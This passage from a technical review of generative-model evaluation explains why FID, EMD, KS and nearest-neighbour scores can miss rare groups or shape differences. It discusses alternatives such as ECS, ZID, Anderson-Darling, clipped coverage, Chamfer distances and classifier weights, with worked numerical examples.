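Nguyen and colleagues did not measure KS or FID, so their claims about both are conjectures. They say that multidimensional versions of KS "seem to have this issue", citing Harrison and colleagues, and consider it likely for FID because it is related to EMD. The mixture calculation supports the conjecture about KS, but it also shows that a small group can raise FID sharply if it is far enough away.

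### Errors of small GANs

An older experiment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shows how a real model goes wrong in sparse regions. In *Generative Adversarial Network Performance in Low-Dimensional Settings* (2021), Jimenez, Koepke and colleagues trained small GANs to reproduce distributions they defined themselves, so they could compare the output with the true distribution instead of another limited set of real data.

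There were six target distributions. The three with one variable had one, two and three clusters. The three with two variables were a single cluster, a pair of clusters and a spiral known as a Swiss roll. For each target, the researchers tried training sets ranging from about five to 1,000 samples, and repeated these steps 100 times for each size:

1. Draw a new training set and train a new GAN on it.
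2. Generate 10,000 samples from the GAN and draw 10,000 new samples from the target.
3. Estimate the EMD between the two sets with Sinkhorn's method.

The error, averaged over the 100 distances, fell in proportion to N^(−0.47) with one variable and N^(−0.19) with two, where N is the size of the training set. Halving the error therefore took about 4 times as many samples with one variable and about 38 times as many with two.

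The histograms showed two kinds of error. In the first, GANs trained on a small set of samples from a single bell curve produced too few samples in the tails. Jimenez and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the training data. For example, ten samples from a bell curve have a 63 percent chance of including none more than two standard deviations from the mean, so a GAN trained on them may have no examples of the tails to learn from.

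The other error was an excess of samples in the gap between clusters, which the researchers call bridge bias. One target was two equal bell curves centered at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only 0.13 percent of the true distribution lies between −2 and 2, but the GANs put considerably more there, even when the training set contained nothing between the clusters. The excess shrank slowly as the training set grew, and extrapolation suggested that removing it would take a very large training set.

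Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the excess arises because a GAN's generator turns nearby lists of random numbers into nearby outputs. If some lists lead to the left cluster and others to the right, the lists in between must lead to outputs in the gap. With two variables, the stray samples lay mostly along the straight line between the clusters.

EMD is a poor way to detect this error. Jimenez and colleagues calculated how high it would be on average for a perfect model, using 10,000 samples in each set:

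| Target | One variable | Two variables |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| Two clusters | 0.072 | 0.042 |
| Three clusters | 0.117 | not tested |
| Swiss roll | not applicable | 0.080 |

Most of the earth-mover's distance of 0.072 for two clusters with one variable comes from chance differences in how many samples fall in each cluster. The difference averages 0.56 percent of the samples, and moving that share 10 units from one cluster to the other adds 0.056 to the distance.

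Suppose that a GAN puts an extra 1 percent of its samples in the gap, about 4 units from the center of the nearest cluster. Moving them back adds roughly 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 to the EMD, well below the 0.072 that a perfect model would score. The increase can be even smaller, because in about half of all comparisons, chance makes the two clusters so unequal that more than 0.5 percent of the mass has to cross the gap anyway. The stray samples are then already partway across and add nothing to the EMD.

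KS would also miss the problem, because the extra samples change the cumulative distribution function by only 0.005, well below the threshold of 0.019. Counting the samples between −2 and 2 would reveal it, since about 13 of the 10,000 real samples should fall there, compared with 113 of the generated ones.

Jimenez and colleagues averaged over 100 GANs, which reduces the random variation and could make a smaller excess detectable. Someone with one trained model and a limited set of real records does not have that advantage.

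### From two variables to large models

Experiments with known distributions can show that an error can occur and that a score can miss it, but they are much less informative about how often this happens in large models. The NIST generator had three hidden layers of 128 units and learned from at most 1,000 samples. Its rates of improvement do not apply to an image model trained on millions of pictures, or to diffusion models, which work differently. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that GANs with few variables may not behave like those with many.

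The explanation for bridge bias applies to image generators better than the size of the bias does. Any generator whose output varies continuously with its random input must produce some outputs between separate clusters. In images, such an output could be a picture that is partly one kind of object and partly another, and Jimenez and colleagues suggest that these bridges may cause some of the poor images that GANs produce. But continuity alone doesn't determine how many samples fall in the gap, because a generator can cross it so quickly that almost none do.

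Labels can also reduce the number of samples that fall between clusters. When Jimenez and colleagues trained a GAN with samples labeled as one of two classes, it produced almost nothing between clusters from different classes, but it still produced samples between two clusters with the same label. An image generator trained with the labels "cat" and "dog" might similarly avoid blending cats with dogs but still blend breeds of dog.

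Eden can't score a large image model directly. Suppose a generated cluster matches the real one except that it is 5 percent too narrow in every direction. With two variables, it covers about 90 percent (0.95²) of the real cluster's area. With 20 variables, it covers only 36 percent of the volume, and with the 2,048 features that FID uses, it covers almost none. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose Eden for two variables and perhaps three, and warn that its scores may become artificially low with more.

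Eden can still compare a table's columns two at a time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest at least about 30 samples in each ring, so five rings need at least 150 samples inside the contours. That is enough for a rough comparison of shapes, but a condition that affects 0.4 percent of patients would appear, on average, in fewer than one of those 150 records.

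## Experiments on FID: different distributions with equal means and covariances

Eden compares the shapes of two distributions, but only in two or three dimensions. FID can handle 2,048 features because it reduces each set of images to a mean and a covariance matrix. Two sets can have the same mean and covariance matrix and still be very different.

### Why a Fréchet distance of zero does not mean equality

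Chen proves that every distribution has a different counterpart with the same mean and covariance, provided that its covariance is finite and not zero. The proof compares the distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance:

- If the two differ, the Gaussian is the counterpart.
- If they are the same, coin tosses supply one. Start at the Gaussian's mean and, for each of its perpendicular axes, toss a coin and move one standard deviation forward or back. The end points have the Gaussian's mean and covariance, but there are only finitely many of them.

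A distance that depends only on means and covariances is zero for such a pair, whichever feature network supplies the numbers.

With one variable, the coin tosses give −1 and 1, each half the time. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, as for a standard normal distribution, so the Fréchet value is 0. The EMD is 0.54 and the KS statistic is 0.34, so both easily detect the difference.

Vashist and colleagues give an example without isolated points. They compare a Gaussian that has independent variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, to a uniform distribution on a cube where each variable ranges from −√3 to √3. The two distributions have equal means and covariances, so the Fréchet distance is again 0. Yet with 32 variables, about 94 percent of the Gaussian's samples lie outside the cube.

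KID would miss this difference too. With its usual kernel, it depends only on averages of products of up to three feature values, and these also match because both distributions are symmetric.

### Heavier tails and the embedded characteristic score

Tam and Engelhardt (2025), in *A Distributional Evaluation of Generative Image Models*, propose the embedded characteristic score (ECS) to detect differences in tails and other aspects of shape. To compute it for one feature, multiply each image's value by a small number T, treat the result as an angle, and mark a point at that angle on a circle of radius 1. The average position of the points is the feature's characteristic function at T. With p features,

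ECS = (1/(pT)) Σⱼ |φⱼ(T) − ψⱼ(T)|

where φⱼ is the characteristic function of feature j for the real images and ψⱼ the one for the generated images. In the cube example, the two averages at T = 1 are 0.607 and 0.570, so ECS is 0.037.

Tam and Engelhardt compared a 32-variable Gaussian with five t distributions, which are bell-shaped but have heavier tails. The fewer degrees of freedom a t distribution has, the heavier its tails. They scaled each one to have the Gaussian's mean and covariance, and drew a million samples from every distribution:

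| Degrees of freedom | Fréchet value, exact distributions | ECS, T = 1 | ECS, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.055 |
| 2.01 | 0 | 0.379 | 0.226 |

The last row exaggerates the practical problem. With 2.01 degrees of freedom, nearly all the variance comes from extremely rare values, and half of the distribution's values lie within 0.06 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the Gaussian. A million samples would typically contain too few extreme values, so the sample variance would be below 0.1 instead of 1, and a Fréchet distance calculated from those samples would be well above zero. The rows for 5 and 10 degrees of freedom are better examples, because a million samples are enough to estimate their variances accurately.

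ECS also has a weakness: it compares each feature separately, so it misses differences in the correlations between features. In the earlier example with real samples at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and generated ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0), ECS is zero, but the Fréchet value is 1 because the correlations are opposite. The two scores can therefore complement each other.

Tam and Engelhardt recommend small values of T, saying that they emphasize tails and overall structure. Chen describes the opposite effect, with smaller values emphasizing differences in location and larger ones emphasizing tails. Chen's description is mathematically correct for features with moderate tails. As T approaches zero, the effect of a difference in means on ECS stays roughly constant, while the effect of a difference in variance shrinks in proportion to T, and the effects of differences in higher moments shrink even faster.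 The scores in the table therefore fall when T is halved.

### Are Inception features Gaussian?

Tam and Engelhardt also tested whether Inception features follow a Gaussian distribution. They used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images for each of two datasets, CIFAR10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), with 1,000 features per image. The Mardia and Henze-Zirkler tests both rejected the Gaussian hypothesis in every case, with p-values too small for the software to represent.

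These results are weaker than they look because both tests require the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when there are only as many images as features. All four Henze-Zirkler statistics are exactly 4,000, four times the number of images, which is the test's defined value when there is no inverse. The tests by Jayasumana and colleagues on 30,000 photographs are better evidence for the same conclusion.

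Non-Gaussian features alone do not make FID wrong. If the real and generated features depart from a Gaussian in the same way, their distributions may match well overall when their means and covariances match. FID can mislead when the two distributions have different shapes.

### Synthetic chest X-rays

In 2026, Tam and Engelhardt revised the paper as *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* and added a test on medical images. They compared real X-rays with the output of a GAN trained on the same collection. They used measurements that doctors can interpret, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest and the size of the left lung relative to the right, instead of Inception features.

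Tam and Engelhardt repeatedly drew pairs of sets from the real X-rays and used the median score as a baseline. ECS for the generated X-rays was about 5 times its baseline, and the Fréchet distance was 2.2 times its own. They take the larger ratio for ECS as a sign of differences in tails and higher moments.

But ECS was 0.021 at T = 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the pattern a difference in means would produce. The ratios are also hard to compare, because sampling error affects the two baselines differently.

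Their histograms are clearer evidence. The generated lung ratios had the right center but too little spread, and lacked the outliers in the real data. The missing outliers matter medically because an unusual lung ratio can be a sign of pneumonia or a collapsed lung. For relative heart width, the model got both the center and the tails wrong. Both errors change the mean or the variance, so they could affect the Fréchet distance.

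### Noise images that score better than photographs

Chen showed that noise optimized for FID can score better than real photographs. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 other real photographs. Repeating the experiment with CIFAR10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images.

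The comparison is biased in favor of the noise. With only 512 images and 2,048 features, most of the 58.6 is sampling error, and the optimization could reduce this error by fitting the particular photographs in the reference set. Chen did not report how the noise scored against a new set of photographs.

A second experiment removes this advantage. Chen constructed a distribution of features with two clusters, gave it the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR10 features, and drew new samples from it:

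| Samples in each set | FID, two-cluster features | FID, real features |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

More samples reduced the sampling error but did not help FID distinguish the two.

Changing the feature network doesn't fix this problem. Chen also fitted a Gaussian to a reference set of real features and measured the Fréchet distance from that set to new samples drawn from the Gaussian. On CIFAR10, with the features reduced to 128 dimensions, the distance was 1.16, compared with 2.52 for real images. With features from DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2, the distances were 33.9 and 76.5. The distances for the Gaussian samples were probably about half as large because the Gaussian had the same mean and covariance as the reference set, so only one set contributed sampling error instead of two.

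A score can also be easy to manipulate even if it is zero only for equal distributions. A distance with a Gaussian kernel has this property, but when Berthet and colleagues altered copies of a single image to match the mean and covariance of real features, it fell to 12 percent of its original value, almost as far as FID did.

### ZID

Chen's alternative, the Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic (ZID), adds up the similarities between pairs of real images and, separately, between pairs of generated images. If the two sets are in different places, both totals tend to be higher than expected by chance. If one set is more spread out, one total can rise while the other falls.

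Chen (2026) explains in *Cursive* why the second pattern is common with many variables. The narrower set forms an inner layer and the wider one an outer shell. The shell is so large that many of its samples are closer to samples in the inner layer than to each other. A score that adds the two totals can miss the difference because the changes cancel.

ZID therefore keeps both the weighted sum of the totals and their difference. It calculates each in three ways: from the ranks of each sample's nearest neighbors, from a Gaussian kernel of ordinary width, and from a narrow kernel that detects unusually close pairs. ZID then expresses each of these six components as the number of standard deviations from the average it would have if the labels "real" and "generated" were assigned at random.

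To combine the components, ZID converts each one to a two-sided normal tail probability and sorts these from r₁, the smallest, to r₆. It multiplies each rᵢ by 6/i, takes the smallest result, capped at 1, and returns its negative logarithm. A single component can produce a high score. If one is 4 standard deviations from its average and the others are close to theirs, the score is 7.9, compared with 9.7 if all six are 4 standard deviations away. A permutation test gives the p-value, and the sign of the differences can indicate whether the generated images are too varied or not varied enough.

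The noise images had a ZID score of 17.2, compared with 0.86 for the real photographs. For 2,000 samples of the two-cluster features, the median score was 84.3, compared with 0.32 for real features.

Chen also applied eight kinds of error to real CIFAR10 features, using 200 samples per set and 128 dimensions. For each kind, the table gives the share of 100 comparisons in which the score was at least as bad for a severe error as for a mild one, where guessing would give 50 percent.

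| Error | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Reduced spread | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Changed correlations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise in directions with little variation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nonlinear dependence | 45% | 61% | 92% |
| Skewness | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Kurtosis (weight of the tails) | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| Two clusters | 55% | 59% | 83% |

For the last four errors, Chen restored the original mean and covariance, and FID did no better than guessing. Its result for reduced spread has a different cause. FID can detect a change in variance, but with so few samples, narrowing the distribution probably reduced the sampling error more than it increased the true distance.

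When Chen removed 2 of CIFAR10's 10 classes, FID detected the loss more often than ZID, 93 percent of the time compared with 85 percent. ZID scores are comparable only when they are computed with the same sample size, feature network and reference set.

### Guidance sweeps

To test ZID on trained models, Chen varied the guidance of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model. Stronger guidance makes the images more typical of the requested class but less varied. The results for one of six ImageNet classes, with 500 images at each setting, were:

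| Guidance | FID | ZID score | ZID's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9 | 4,100 | Too varied |
| 2 | 20.2 | 3,200 | Not varied enough |
| 4 | 27.7 | 26,000 | Not varied enough |
| 8 | 38.4 | 69,000 | Not varied enough |

FID was similar at the weakest and strongest settings, although the samples were too varied at the first and not varied enough at the second. ZID distinguished these two errors, and its results followed the same pattern in all six classes. Samples from SiT-XL/2, a related model, changed in the same way.

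FID and ZID were often best at the same setting. Averaged over the classes, both were best at a guidance of 2. Their best settings differed in two individual classes, where ZID was best at a guidance of 1. FID was already worse at the weakest and strongest settings than in the middle, so ZID was mainly useful here for showing what had gone wrong.

### Gaussian mixtures and particle jets

Kansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, first tested several scores on a two-variable Gaussian. They distorted it in seven ways, two of which replaced it with a mixture of two Gaussians that had the same overall mean and covariance. The table gives each score's rise above its value for undistorted samples, in units of the uncertainty in that value:

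| Distortion | EMD | Kernel distance | Fréchet Gaussian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 0.1 standard deviations | 7 | 3 | 134 |
| Correlation removed | 16 | 19 | 336 |
| Variances and covariance divided by 10 | 241 | 204 | 11,230 |
| First mixture | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Second mixture | 44 | 16 | 0 |

The Fréchet Gaussian distance, extrapolated to unlimited samples, was generally the most sensitive to changes in the mean or covariance, but the kernel distance responded more strongly when the researchers multiplied the variances and covariance by 10. The Fréchet distance missed both mixtures. The kernel distance detected them only with a fourth-order kernel, not with the third-order kernel that KID uses.

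EMD was at a disadvantage in this comparison because computing it became impractical beyond about 1,000 samples, while the Fréchet calculation used batches of at least 20,000.

Kansal and colleagues then turned to simulated jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. They described each jet with 36 quantities that summarize how its energy is distributed, and again tried seven distortions. Five of them gave these results, in the same units:

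| Distortion | EMD, jet mass only | EMD, 36 quantities | Kernel, 36 quantities | Fréchet, 36 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet masses blurred | 37 | 6 | 30 | 580 |
| Tail of jet masses removed | 7 | 0.06 | 6 | 66 |
| All particle features blurred | 28 | 14 | 70 | 610 |
| Particle momentum blurred | 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 64 |
| Particle momentum shifted | 111 | 4 | 360 | 830 |

The Fréchet distance was the most sensitive to all seven distortions, including the missing tail. Very heavy jets are rare, but removing them probably changes the means and covariances of the 36 quantities enough to be detected. Two neural networks trained to distinguish real jets from distorted ones did no better than chance on the missing tail.

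Kansal and colleagues call the Fréchet distance on such quantities the Fréchet physics distance (FPD). They recommend using it with a kernel distance on the same quantities and EMD on individual ones, because the other two can detect differences that FPD misses.

FPD was useful for comparing two GANs that were hard to tell apart by histograms or EMD. The FPD was 0.00030 for MPGAN and 0.00066 for GAPT, a faster model, compared with 0.00008 for real jets. The kernel distance did not separate the two models.

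Later physics studies have used or recommended measures besides FPD. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues combined EMD with other distances, and Grossi and colleagues recommended faster one-dimensional methods.

### Low weight and missing shape

FID can miss an error that affects too few samples to change the mean or covariance much. Such an error still produces a small positive distance, which a large enough sample can reveal. FID cannot detect an error that changes the shape of the distribution without changing its mean or covariance, regardless of sample size, even if the error affects most of the data, as in the cube example.

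Both can happen together. In the earlier example, 1 percent of the real values were in a cluster around 6, and one model reproduced the main group but omitted the cluster. Suppose another model produces a single bell curve with the same mean (0.06) and variance (1.356) as the full data.

| Model | EMD | KS | Fréchet value | Share of values above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group only | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.02% |
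| Wider bell curve | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.16% |

In the real data, 1 percent of values are above 3.5. The second model still lacks the cluster and also gets the main group wrong, but its Fréchet value is perfect. It scores worse than the first model on both EMD and KS. Tuning a model to reduce the Fréchet value could therefore worsen its fit without adding the rare cases.

### How often trained models have the wrong shape

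Most of these examples were deliberately constructed to have equal means and covariances. Ordinary training does not usually match them so precisely, and errors in a trained model often change the mean or covariance as well as the shape of the distribution. For example, Chen made a StyleGAN2 model's faces progressively less varied and compared them with its normal output. FID rose with each reduction in variety, from 6.0 to 57.9. FID also improved when a diffusion model for CIFAR10 used more sampling steps.

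The risk is greater when a generator trains directly on the Fréchet distance. Vashist and colleagues measured an FID of 0.39 for two such generators, while a random set of 50,000 real training images scored 0.85. At that level, FID is of little use for finding the generators' remaining errors.

A model can also match the mean and covariance by copying training images, without reproducing the full distribution. A model that only repeated those 50,000 of the 1.2 million training images would get the same FID of 0.85, which is better than every model in the comparison by Vashist and colleagues not trained on a Fréchet loss.

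They also found cases where the Fréchet distance and nearest-neighbor distances disagreed, with both computed on DINOv2 features. The Fréchet distance was lower for Priming-L, a one-step generator, than for DiT-XL/2 (88 versus 109). But DiT-XL/2's images were closer on average to their nearest real images, and real images were slightly closer to their nearest DiT-XL/2 images. Differences in either shape or proportions could explain this, since nearest-neighbor distances depend little on how often each kind of image appears. The two calculations also scaled the features differently.

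None of these studies measures how often trained models match the mean and covariance of the real features but not the shape of their distribution. One could test this by shifting and stretching a trained model's features until their mean and covariance equal those of the real features, then applying a test that is sensitive to shape. Any difference beyond the real-real baseline would be one that FID cannot detect. Chen restored means and covariances in this way for artificial errors, but not for the output of trained generators.

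## Adding measures that examine low-density regions

When physicists simplify a conventional simulation, they usually know which effects they have left out. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) points out that a generative network has no comparable built-in way to show what it is missing. An evaluator who needs the rare cases therefore has to look for them directly, most simply by counting them.

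### Counting samples in named regions

The first step is to list the regions that matter to the people who will use the data. For the hospital ward, the list might include stays of more than 14 days, patients in their twenties who stay about three weeks, and ages from 30 to 65, where there should be no patients. The next step is to count the real and generated samples in each region.

A region with probability e holds about ne of n samples. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(ne), so its relative error is about 1/√(ne).

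| Probability of the region | Expected count in 10,000 samples | Relative error | Samples needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 32% | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Ten real samples from a group are enough to detect that the group is missing from the generated set. If the real set has ten and the generated set has none, the p-value is 0.002. But if the generated set has five, the p-value is 0.30, so a model that halves the group's share would probably go unnoticed. Detecting the halving four times out of five takes about 47,000 samples in each set.

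Generating more samples improves only the estimate of how much of the model's output falls in the region. A million generated samples would contain about 1,000 from the region, with an error of 3 percent. But ten real records out of 10,000 are compatible with any true share from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent, and only more real data can narrow that range.

It's best to choose the regions before seeing the model's output, because someone who searches for the worst region afterward will find one that looks bad. Counting the samples in each region also can't reveal an error in a region that nobody listed, and it ignores what the samples look like, so a model could pass by producing the same infected patient 40 times.

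A person or a program has to label each image before it can be counted. If a rare class makes up 0.4 percent of 10,000 images, and the labeling software wrongly assigns 1 percent of the other images to it, the count includes about 100 mistakes and only 40 true cases.

### Giving the tails more weight

When the concern is a tail rather than a particular group, a weighted test doesn't require choosing a cutoff. The KS test often misses errors in the tails because its threshold must allow for the larger noise near the median. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, nevertheless recommends KS for extremes because it can detect large discrepancies in the tails.

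Theodore Anderson and Donald Darling proposed a test in 1952 that corrects for this difference in noise. For two sets of samples, pool all N = n + m values and sort them. If Rᵢ is the number of real samples among the i lowest values, then

A² = (1/nm) Σᵢ (N·Rᵢ − n·i)² / (i(N − i))

where i runs from 1 to N − 1. The numerator grows when the lowest i values contain too many or too few real samples. The denominator is small at both ends, so a gap at the 99th percentile counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap at the median. For the real samples {1, 2, 3, 4} and the generated samples {2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5}, A² is 1.34. A perfect model averages 1, and the 5 percent threshold for large samples is 2.49.

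In the earlier example where 1 percent of real values form a cluster at 6, a model without the cluster has an average A² of about 3.4 with 10,000 samples in each set. The Anderson-Darling test would detect the loss in roughly two-thirds of comparisons, while KS would usually miss it. But a model that keeps the cluster and shifts every value by 0.06 averages about 9, so the model without the rare cases still scores better. The test is also poor at detecting the loss of a rare cluster in the middle of the data. With clusters at −10, 0 and 10, losing the middle cluster, which holds 1 percent of the values, raises the average A² only from 1 to about 1.2.

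Another option is to compute a distance on the tail alone. *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (2023) keeps only the real and generated samples farther than r from the origin, computes a Wasserstein distance between the two sets, and divides it by r².

Without that division, which affects both models equally, the EMD above 3.5 is about 2.2 for the model that lacks the cluster at 6 and about 0.05 for the shifted model. Both models had an EMD of 0.06 on all the data.

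The restricted distance treats the samples beyond the threshold as a complete distribution, so it ignores how many there are. A model that produces a tenth as many long stays as it should, but with the right spread of lengths, gets a perfect score. If no generated sample passes the threshold, the distance is undefined. Anyone reporting it should therefore also give the numbers of real and generated samples beyond the threshold. A higher threshold r focuses on more extreme cases but leaves fewer samples to compare.

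### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Thresholds are hard to choose when the data have many variables or consist of image features. Nearest-neighbor measures instead use the data to define where samples are expected, and most score realism and coverage separately.

The method begins by drawing a ball around each real sample, just large enough to reach its kth nearest real neighbor. Balls are small where data are dense and large where they are sparse. Four measures use such balls:

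- **Precision** is the share of generated samples that fall inside at least one real sample's ball.
- **Recall** reverses the roles. It is the share of real samples inside at least one ball drawn around a generated sample.
- **Density** is the average number of real balls that contain each generated sample, divided by k.
- **Coverage** is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated sample.

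These measures are most lenient in sparse regions, where the balls are large and where a user may need the measures to be strict. Suppose the real samples are {0, 1, 2, 10}, the generated samples are {0.5, 1.5, 6, 14} and k = 1. The real sample at 10 is 8 away from its nearest neighbor, so its ball runs from 2 to 18 and contains both 6 and 14. Precision, recall and coverage are all 1, and density is 1.5, although half of the generated samples are 4 units from the nearest real one.

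*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced density and coverage to reduce such problems. In a comparison of two sets of samples from the same 64-variable Gaussian, for which a good measure should be close to 1, precision was only 0.68 and recall 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97.

When the real and generated sets are large and equal in size, a perfect model's coverage depends only on k, not on the data or the number of variables. A real sample is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbors, among all the other samples in both sets, are all real. Each neighbor is equally likely to be real or generated, so the chance that all k are real is 1/2ᵏ. With k = 5, a perfect model's coverage is therefore about 0.969.

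Naeem and colleagues also took a mixture of ten clusters and gradually moved the generated samples into one of them. Recall did not reflect the lost diversity until that cluster held 90 percent of the samples, because a few samples elsewhere were enough to produce large balls. Coverage fell gradually. When the researchers added a GAN's strangest images to its output, recall rose by more than 11 percent for faces and 15 percent for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2 percent.

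Density is harder to interpret. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025) show in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* that it approaches 1 as the sets and k grow, even for a poor model. The metric in effect averages the ratio of generated to real probability density over the real data. High ratios where the model produces too many samples offset low ratios where it produces too few, so the average is 1 as long as the generated samples fall where real data occur.

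None of the four measures gives a rare group more weight than its share of the data. If the ward's model omits the 40 infected patients among 10,000, coverage falls only from about 0.969 to 0.965. Computing coverage within the group makes the error obvious, because about 39 of the 40 patients should have a generated sample in their ball and probably none do.

Räisä and colleagues ran simple checks on these measures and eight variants. All the measures failed when the real and generated data had no overlap in one variable but matched in many others, because the matching variables dominated the distances. None of the six diversity measures behaved correctly when a single wide cluster replaced two separate ones. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these measures can help compare models but can't establish that a particular model is good.

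### Clipped density and coverage

In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) try to make the scores meaningful on their own. They found that one model of CIFAR10 images had a density of 2.47, and traced this inflated score to unusual real images with very large balls.

Clipped Density limits every ball's radius to the median radius and caps each generated sample's contribution at 1. In the small example, the ball around 10 shrinks to a radius of 1 and no longer contains 6 or 14. The other two generated samples contribute 1 each, so the score is 0.5 instead of 1.5. A final step divides the score by the one the real data get when compared with themselves.

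Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in the ball around each real sample, divides by k and limits the result to 1. A full score therefore requires about as many generated samples as real ones near each real sample, rather than just one. Salvy and colleagues rescale the average so that replacing a share x of perfect samples with noise gives a score of 1 − x. When they mixed noise images into real CIFAR10 pictures, Clipped Coverage was the only coverage measure that fell linearly as the share of noise increased. The best generators of CIFAR10 images scored about 0.4, equivalent to a set with 40 percent good samples.

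They also tested a missing rare class by gradually adding trucks to the real set only, while the generated set contained eight other kinds of CIFAR10 image. Clipped Coverage fell as the number of trucks grew, while Clipped Density stayed level, as it should, because the generated images were still realistic.

Salvy and colleagues report a response when trucks made up only 0.00125 percent of the real set, but in a set of about 20,000 images that would be a quarter of one truck. They probably meant a fraction of 0.00125, or 25 trucks. The drop in score was visible because the other images stayed the same. In a separate test with 50,000 ImageNet images per set, Clipped Coverage varied between repeats with a standard deviation of up to 0.008. Omitting a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data would lower the score by only about 0.001, which is too little to distinguish from noise in an ordinary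 comparison.

Both clipped measures also failed the check in which only one of many variables was wrong. They correct for outliers, but they still depend on distances that combine all the variables.

### Variety within each group

A model can produce every kind of sample and still make those of each kind too similar. Fox and colleagues call this mode shrinkage and propose Recall Entropy to detect it. For each generated sample, the measure multiplies the logarithm of the distance to the kth nearest generated neighbor by the number of variables. It then averages these values and subtracts the same average for real samples, with a small correction if the sets differ in size. A negative score means the generated samples are packed too closely.

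They tested it on ImageNet pictures generated by a diffusion model with increasingly strong guidance, which made the images within each class more alike. Recall Entropy fell clearly, while coverage barely changed. When they removed whole classes from another model's output, coverage fell and Recall Entropy stayed nearly level. The two measures are therefore useful together, but Recall Entropy is also an average over all samples, so a rare group in which every image looks the same would hardly affect it.

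### Measuring distances instead of drawing balls

In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues proposed dropping the balls altogether. Their method uses the Chamfer distance, which researchers in computer vision use to compare three-dimensional shapes, but reports its two directions separately:

- **Chamfer-Fidelity** is the average distance from each generated sample to its nearest real one.
- **Chamfer-Coverage** is the average distance from each real sample to its nearest generated one.

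Lower values are better. For the four real and four generated samples above, Chamfer-Fidelity is (0.5 + 0.5 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.25 and Chamfer-Coverage is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 4)/4 = 1.375. Both detect an error that precision, recall and coverage do not.

Vashist and colleagues found the same advantage with images. They added increasing noise to the compressed codes of 5,000 photographs, which visibly damaged the pictures. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00, while Chamfer-Fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0.

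In another test, they used only real ImageNet pictures and changed how often 100 of the 1,000 classes appeared:

| Share of pictures from the 100 classes | FID | Recall | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 0.76 | 0.711 | 10.09 |
| 20% | 1.32 | 0.714 | 10.10 |
| 50% | 7.72 | 0.712 | 10.26 |
| 90% | 26.64 | 0.740 | 11.14 |

Recall moved in the wrong direction, while Chamfer-Coverage moved in the right direction but hardly changed when the share of the 100 classes doubled. Both Chamfer measures are weak tests of proportion because a single nearby sample is enough to keep a distance short. FID was a much better test of proportion here.

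How well Chamfer-Coverage detects a missing rare group depends on the number of variables. In the one-variable example with 10,000 samples, Chamfer-Coverage is about 0.02 for the model that lacks the cluster at 6 and below 0.001 for the model that shifts everything by 0.06. Unlike EMD, it clearly ranks the missing cluster as the worse error, because almost every real sample still has a close generated neighbor after a small shift.

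Even two sets of real pictures are far apart when compared by image features. Vashist and colleagues found that removing half of the ImageNet classes, the smallest removal they tested, raised Chamfer-Coverage from 10.09 to 11.23. If the effect is proportional, removing ten classes would raise it by about 0.02, while using 30,000 real pictures instead of 50,000 raised it by 0.34 in a related test. The loss of ten classes could therefore go unnoticed in the average unless the compared sets were the same size and the baseline distance between real sets was measured carefully.

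The individual distances are more useful for finding rare cases than their average. Vashist and colleagues sorted real images by their distance from the nearest generated one, and averaged the distances over four models to find images that all four covered poorly. An evaluator can do the same with patient records and check whether the worst-covered ones have something in common. Measuring each record's distance to its nearest real neighbor also helps, because a unique patient will be far from both real and generated records.

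### Training a classifier to find the differences

Distances give every variable a fixed influence, but a classifier can learn which variables help distinguish real samples from generated ones. It is trained on half of the samples and tested on the other half. If the two distributions are equal, it can do no better than chance.

With equal numbers of real and generated samples, an ideal classifier's output C(x) is the probability that a sample at x is real. The weight

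w(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x))

is then the real density divided by the generated density. A weight well above 1 marks a region where the model produces too little, and a weight near 0 marks one where it produces too much. In the example with the cluster at 6, values above 3.5 are about 44 times as common in the real data as in the output of the model without the cluster.

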